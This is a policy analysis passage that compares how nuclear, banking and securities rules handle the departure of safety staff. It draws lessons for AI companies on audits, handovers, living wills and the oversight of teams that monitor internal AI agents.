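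In Illinois, the resignation of a named contact counts as a material change to the filing, and failing to correct false information can cost a company $1,000 a day. But the agency would learn only that a contact had changed, and might not know that the person who left had run the monitoring of internal agents. If the company had named three lawyers as its contacts, its entire safety team could leave without affecting the filing.

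The yearly audit should reveal more, though possibly much later. If the previous auditor finished in August 2028, the next might not finish until August 2029, and the public might not see the report until September, a year after the resignations. By then the company may have hired a capable new team. The audit would still be useful if the auditor looked back at the months since the resignations. She might find that a release in November went ahead without the required signature, or that the interim head couldn't pause an agent without asking the head of research.

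The state could get an earlier hint from the quarterly summaries of internal risk it receives. For example, the September summary might rely on a test by the deputy who had just left, and the December one might repeat her result for a newer model. An official would notice this only by comparing the two summaries, and could then ask who had rerun the test.

### The objection that audits add paperwork without expertise

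Some critics expect laws like these to produce more documents without making anyone safer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork of state laws regulating AI developers and reports that the Trump administration strongly opposed such laws. Each law has its own reporting deadlines and recipients, and complying with them all would take time from a safety team that had just lost its leaders.

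Expertise is a serious concern because evaluators, companies and regulators all want to hire the same few specialists. Illinois's competence rule is also loose, since an auditing firm could claim to comply because it once hired a suitable contractor. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. Training enough specialists in that time will be difficult, and some firms may sell audits they aren't equipped to do.

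However, much of an audit doesn't require rare expertise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares the cost of different kinds of audit. Testing a model's behaviour is expensive and requires scarce specialists, but ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work of checking logs, access and monitoring systems. Checking who has authority to stop a release takes even less technical skill. In the resignation case, a competent general auditor could find the missing signature, the vacant post and the interim head who can't pause an agent, but couldn't judge whether the unread alerts had pointed to real danger.

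The paperwork also overlaps. Under SB 315, a developer can put the information required for a transparency report in its system card, and the EU code lets it cite reports the AI Office already has. A company could maintain one framework with a few additions for each jurisdiction, but it would still have to track several deadlines.

Suppose ten auditors work on a company for 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week and $500 an hour. The audit would cost $2.4 million, which is less than half a percent of revenue for even the smallest company that needs an Illinois audit, and a tiny fraction for the leading developers. These figures are invented, but the real cost would have to be many times higher to become a serious burden.

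The penalties may be too low to deter a company from skipping its first audit. It would save $2.4 million and pay at most $1 million. The penalty could exceed the cost of an audit only for later violations, at up to $3 million each. Bad publicity would probably deter the best-known developers, but a larger penalty for missing an audit would be more reliable.

The critics are right about audits that check only whether documents exist. SB 315 requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which lets an auditor go further, but it doesn't list the tests she must run. The state could recommend unannounced calls to deputies, like those in the worked audit of internal agents. These calls would cost very little, and two of them would have gone unanswered in September 2028.

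## How nuclear and banking rules deal with the loss of safety staff

Before a British nuclear operator dissolves a safety team, it must assess how the change could affect safety, and the regulator can order it to stop. A senior manager can leave a British bank without anyone's permission, but the bank must give their successor the information needed to do the job. AI laws have no close equivalent of either rule.

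### Licence condition 36

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to the licence of every nuclear site in Great Britain. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, includes the full text of the condition on staffing. The operator must keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and must control any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. It must grade each change by its importance for safety and document why the change is safe. If ONR orders the operator to halt a change, it can't resume without ONR's consent.

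To judge a change, the operator needs a description of the organisation it is supposed to have. The industry calls this the nuclear baseline. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), it should include every role that could affect nuclear safety, even indirectly, with the number of people and the skills required. This covers control-room staff and the people who write safety cases as well as managers. ONR doesn't accept the current number of staff as proof that there are enough. The operator has to show that people have enough time for all their roles, and that nobody both runs an activity and oversees it.

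The operator also looks for weak points, such as a role that only one person can fill, an approaching retirement or a dependence on contractors, and should have a succession plan for them. If someone will be away for more than four weeks, the operator should formally assess the risk. It should review the whole baseline at least once a year and, between reviews, watch for signs of strain such as a growing backlog, excessive hours or poorer work.

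Under such a rule, the baseline would have listed the engineer who read the alert queue as the only person in her role, and her company would have needed a plan for replacing her while she still worked there. After she left, it would have had to show how it would manage the gap. ONR lists recruiting, moving staff, using contractors, and reducing or delaying the work as options. An AI company could apply the last option by withdrawing its agents' widest permissions whenever fewer than two qualified people are available to review severe alerts.

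### How operators grade a reorganisation

ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives four illustrative categories, though operators may use their own:

| Category | What could happen if the change goes wrong | Example | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major reduction in safety, on and off the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of an important safety function | Senior managers and the operator's nuclear safety committee. ONR must agree first |
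| 2 | A significant reduction across much of a site | A significant cut to a team with a safety role | A senior manager, often with the committee's advice. ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on agreeing first |
| 3 | A minor reduction in one plant or department | A small cut to a team | The person proposing it or a local manager, after someone independent checks the category. ONR can inspect the register of changes |
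| 4 | Little or nothing | Staff leaving when a project ends | As for category 3 |

The category depends on how much harm the change could do if it were badly planned or carried out, without counting any precautions. A manager therefore can't lower the category by promising a thorough handover. Reviewers should also watch for "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large change into small ones that each look harmless.

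For the two highest categories, the operator writes a detailed risk assessment and a plan. ONR recommends consulting the staff affected, because many have unique knowledge of how they do their work. The operator can introduce the change in stages, have people shadow the new arrangement before it starts, and keep the change reversible. It should finish the preparations needed for each part of the change before that part goes ahead.

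ONR gives the example of an operator that downgrades its head of safety, who is then no longer on the board or among the top executives, so the board may lose independent advice. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research. That change would probably have reached category 2, because it moved an important safety responsibility. OpenAI might have had a good case for it, but would have had to write that case down beforehand.

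ONR also expects operators to examine the cumulative effect of several changes. Such a review would have been useful at OpenAI, where each closure of a safety team might have seemed manageable by itself.

Replacing one qualified person with another doesn't usually trigger the condition, because a separate licence condition covers individual competence. ONR expects that it will rarely use its power to halt a change, and it can't halt a resignation. When someone leaves unexpectedly, the operator relies on its existing succession plan.

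### Scoring the knowledge that would be lost

*Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2017, describes a way to decide whose knowledge to capture first. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The first score measures how soon the employer expects the person to leave, rather than how likely they are to leave.

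| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge needed for the post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and unwritten. Training takes 3 to 5 years, and no replacement is ready |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but partly documented or available at another site. Training takes 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues. Training takes 1 to 2 years |
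| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear, current procedures. Training takes less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common. New recruits need little training |

The employer should act immediately if the total is 20 to 25. At 16 to 19 it should plan when and how to replace the person, at 10 to 15 it should look ahead to filling the post, and below 10 it need only decide whether it will want a replacement. Eskom, the South African power company, uses the same two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

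The IAEA designed the method for nuclear organisations, but the next table applies it, as an illustration, to a hypothetical AI monitoring lead. She is the only person who knows why the alert thresholds are set where they are, and nobody else is ready to do her job.

| Situation | Departure score | Post score | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has no plans to leave | 1 | 5 | 5 | Decide whether the post would need a replacement |
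| She gives notice | 5 | 5 | 25 | Act immediately |
| She gives notice after writing down her reasons and training a deputy | 5 | 3 | 15 | Look ahead to filling the post |

The first row is a poor guide for an AI company, because she could give notice the next morning. The scale suits a plant whose engineers mostly leave by retiring, on dates their employer can predict years ahead. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a plan to retain the knowledge of anyone whose post scores 5, whatever the total. But a colleague with no plans to leave whose post scores 4 would total only 4, and the company would not have to act.

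An AI company could give everyone a departure score of 5. The ranking would then depend only on the post, which is cruder but seems safer in an industry where Dylan Scandinaro led OpenAI's Preparedness team for about five months. The training times need changing too, because hardly anyone has spent three to five years learning to monitor systems that change every few months. It would be better to ask how many weeks someone else would need to learn to run the alert queue safely.

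The IAEA says managers also tend to score their best performers too highly, so it wants the management team to check the scores together. For the highest-scoring employees, a plan states what they know that others need, who will capture it and by when. A trained interviewer often talks to the employee about skills such as recognising patterns and solving unusual problems. The interviewer might go through old alerts with the monitoring lead and ask why she dismissed each one.

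### The senior managers regime in British finance

British banking rules cover what happens when one person takes over from another. Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016, people in specified senior posts need a regulator's approval. Each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they are answerable for. The firm combines these posts in a responsibilities map. The map helps the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) identify who is accountable if something goes wrong, according to its *Senior managers and certification regime*.

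FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* applies the rules on maps and handovers to banks, larger insurers and certain other firms with stricter duties. FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager, and the people who supervise that manager, whatever the manager could reasonably expect to need for the job by the first day. The firm must also have a written policy for doing this and keep records of the steps it took.

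Under FCA guidance, handover material should be useful to the successor, "not just a record", and should include the predecessor's opinions. The examples on the right show how an AI company might apply this guidance.

| What the FCA expects | What a departing head of AI monitoring might write |
|---|---|
| Judgement and opinion | I don't trust our third test, because the newest models seem to recognise it |
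| Priorities | Lower the alert threshold first. The new dashboard can wait |
| Possible breaches of the rules | We may have missed the 30-minute limit on four severe alerts in March |
| Regulators' unresolved concerns | The EU's AI Office asked about sessions we don't log, and we haven't answered |

A handover like this would have prevented the threshold mistake in the earlier example. An engineer who volunteers her doubts about a test may look disloyal, so the handover would be easier to write if everyone had to fill in a section on such doubts.

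The duty falls on the firm, not the person leaving. The predecessor can write a handover certificate, but the FCA accepts that this won't always be practical. TISA, a trade body for savings and investment firms, says in *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019) that the most common solution is for senior managers to keep a "living will", a regularly updated document that lists open issues, how they are dealing with them and where to find important files, in case they suddenly fall ill or die.

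Living wills would also help with dismissals, since a company is unlikely to get a cooperative handover from someone it has fired. One could have helped Korbak's replacement as OpenAI's contact for METR.

Approval by a regulator would transfer less easily to AI companies. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes shortening the three-month deadline for regulators to decide applications. The regime's 12-week rule already lets a firm cover some unexpected absences without prior approval, and the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) includes changes to it. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that firms responding to the PRA had asked it to relax the policy. Three months of vetting could have taken up more than half of Scandinaro's time as head of Preparedness.

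### Telling investors who has left

US law relies on public disclosure. A listed company must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days when its chief executive, president or head of finance, accounting or operations leaves. The same rule covers directors and the highly paid executives named in the company's latest pay disclosures. The company doesn't have to explain why an officer left, but if a director resigns because of a disagreement over how the company operates, it generally has to describe the disagreement.

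This rule would cover a head of AI safety only if they also held one of the listed posts, performed similar functions or were among the named executives. Most heads of AI safety probably don't meet any of these conditions. An AI company with no publicly traded securities generally has no such duty for anyone.

A listed company must disclose more when it changes the firm that audits its accounts. It must report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe certain disagreements over accounting or auditing from roughly the past two years. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's report, and the company must file that letter publicly.

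The rule covers financial auditors, so a company wouldn't have to file this report if METR stopped assessing its safety controls. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be valuable. Any of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Under such a rule, the company would have had to announce its withdrawal, and METR could have said whether the company's explanation was accurate. The auditor rule seems a better model than the rule for officers, because readers learn about the dispute and hear from both sides.

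### What the Columbia inquiry concluded

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the flight, engineers tried to estimate the damage using a computer model called Crater.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how Boeing, a NASA contractor, had recently moved responsibility for this analysis from California to Houston. Few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002, NASA's shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions. The programme had a transition plan, but the Board found that it hadn't fully carried out the plan and that training for the replacements was uneven.

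Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from their colleagues in California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Crater was designed to model. The engineer who used it had reservations about applying it to such a large piece, but didn't consult the more experienced California team.

The Board named the foam strike as the physical cause of the accident and did not conclude that the loss of expertise caused it. The organisational causes it listed included years of limited resources, schedule pressure, reliance on past success, and barriers that kept safety information from reaching decision-makers. The move to Houston weakened the assessment of the damage. A better assessment might have led to a rescue attempt, which NASA judged difficult but feasible in a study for the Board.

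NASA had done much of what condition 36 would require. It assessed the reorganisation in advance, correctly identified the danger and planned precautions, but let the work move before they were complete. For an AI company, this suggests that a review before dissolving a team is worth little unless someone can delay the change until the successors have shown they can do the work.

### Evidence that the rules reduce harm

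The evidence is thin. The Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group*, an industry body, says that a lack of organisational capability is a common theme in major accidents such as Bhopal and Fukushima. That supports treating lost capability as a hazard but doesn't show that a licence condition prevents it. Inquiries also concentrate on organisations that failed, so they don't show how many others lost similar expertise without an accident.

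Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that the effect of even a good rule would be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's nuclear sites had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and that a staffing rule halved it. The chance of 20 years without an accident would rise from 67% to 82%, so an accident-free record would be likely with or without the rule.

The IAEA says its scoring method has proved useful at a number of nuclear plants. But one of its suggested signs of success is fulfilling more than 80% of an organisation's retention plans, which doesn't show whether successors made fewer mistakes. HM Treasury collected detailed feedback on the effectiveness of the senior managers regime, but opinions from firms that have to comply are weak evidence about harm.

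AI companies could test the rules better than nuclear operators can, because they can stage incidents safely. A company could give half its new monitoring staff a full handover and the other half the usual files, then compare how many planted alerts each group recognised. With enough new staff, a few months of this test would reveal more than decades of accident statistics.

### What AI companies could adopt

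Named posts and working deputies are the easiest parts of these rules to transfer to AI. A living will for everyone who runs a monitor or decides on releases would also take little effort, though somebody would need to read it occasionally and ask questions. These measures are worth adopting even without proof that they prevent accidents, because they plainly make a successor's job easier.

A review before a company dissolves a safety team would also fit. Companies choose when to reorganise, so they can usually wait 20 working days for the review. The reviewer would ask who will take over each duty, whether that person has already done it under supervision, and whether the team's work would be harder to restart than to stop. If the closure would move the only people able to interpret alerts, the company would delay it until others had passed a test on interpreting past alerts.

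Such a review could discourage companies from creating safety teams if closing one is difficult but never creating one is easy. The nuclear baseline largely avoids this problem by starting from the duties an operator has to perform, whatever teams it has. An AI company's baseline should therefore require someone to review severe alerts and someone to have the power to stop a release, but let the company decide which teams they belong to. That would also allow a reorganisation like OpenAI's, with specialists closer to the engineers, as long as someone still performed each duty.

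The pace of AI development is a harder problem, because a yearly review might describe monitors that the company has already replaced. ONR faces a milder version of this problem with nuclear plants under construction. It accepts a series of baselines for them and suggests pausing between phases to confirm that the right people are in place. An AI company could make the same check before each major training run and each release to its own staff. Living wills should focus on decisions that still have effects, such as exceptions and thresholds.

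When monitoring leads have short tenures, a company spends more of its time training successors. If a lead stays for ten months and training a deputy takes three, the company is training someone almost a third of the time. It could reduce this burden by rotating several engineers through the alert queue, so that more than one person always has recent experience. Robinson called for this kind of redundancy.

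The largest difference is that AI developers don't need a licence. A nuclear operator can't run its site without one, which gives ONR great influence even if it rarely halts a change. Even under the new AI laws, no regulator approves a developer's staffing before the developer trains a model. Until one does, a company could give its board's safety committee the power to halt a reorganisation and publish each use of that power. The directors would be less independent than ONR, and the company could take the power away. But they could at least ask for the staged alerts and check, before the old team left, whether the new team recognised them.
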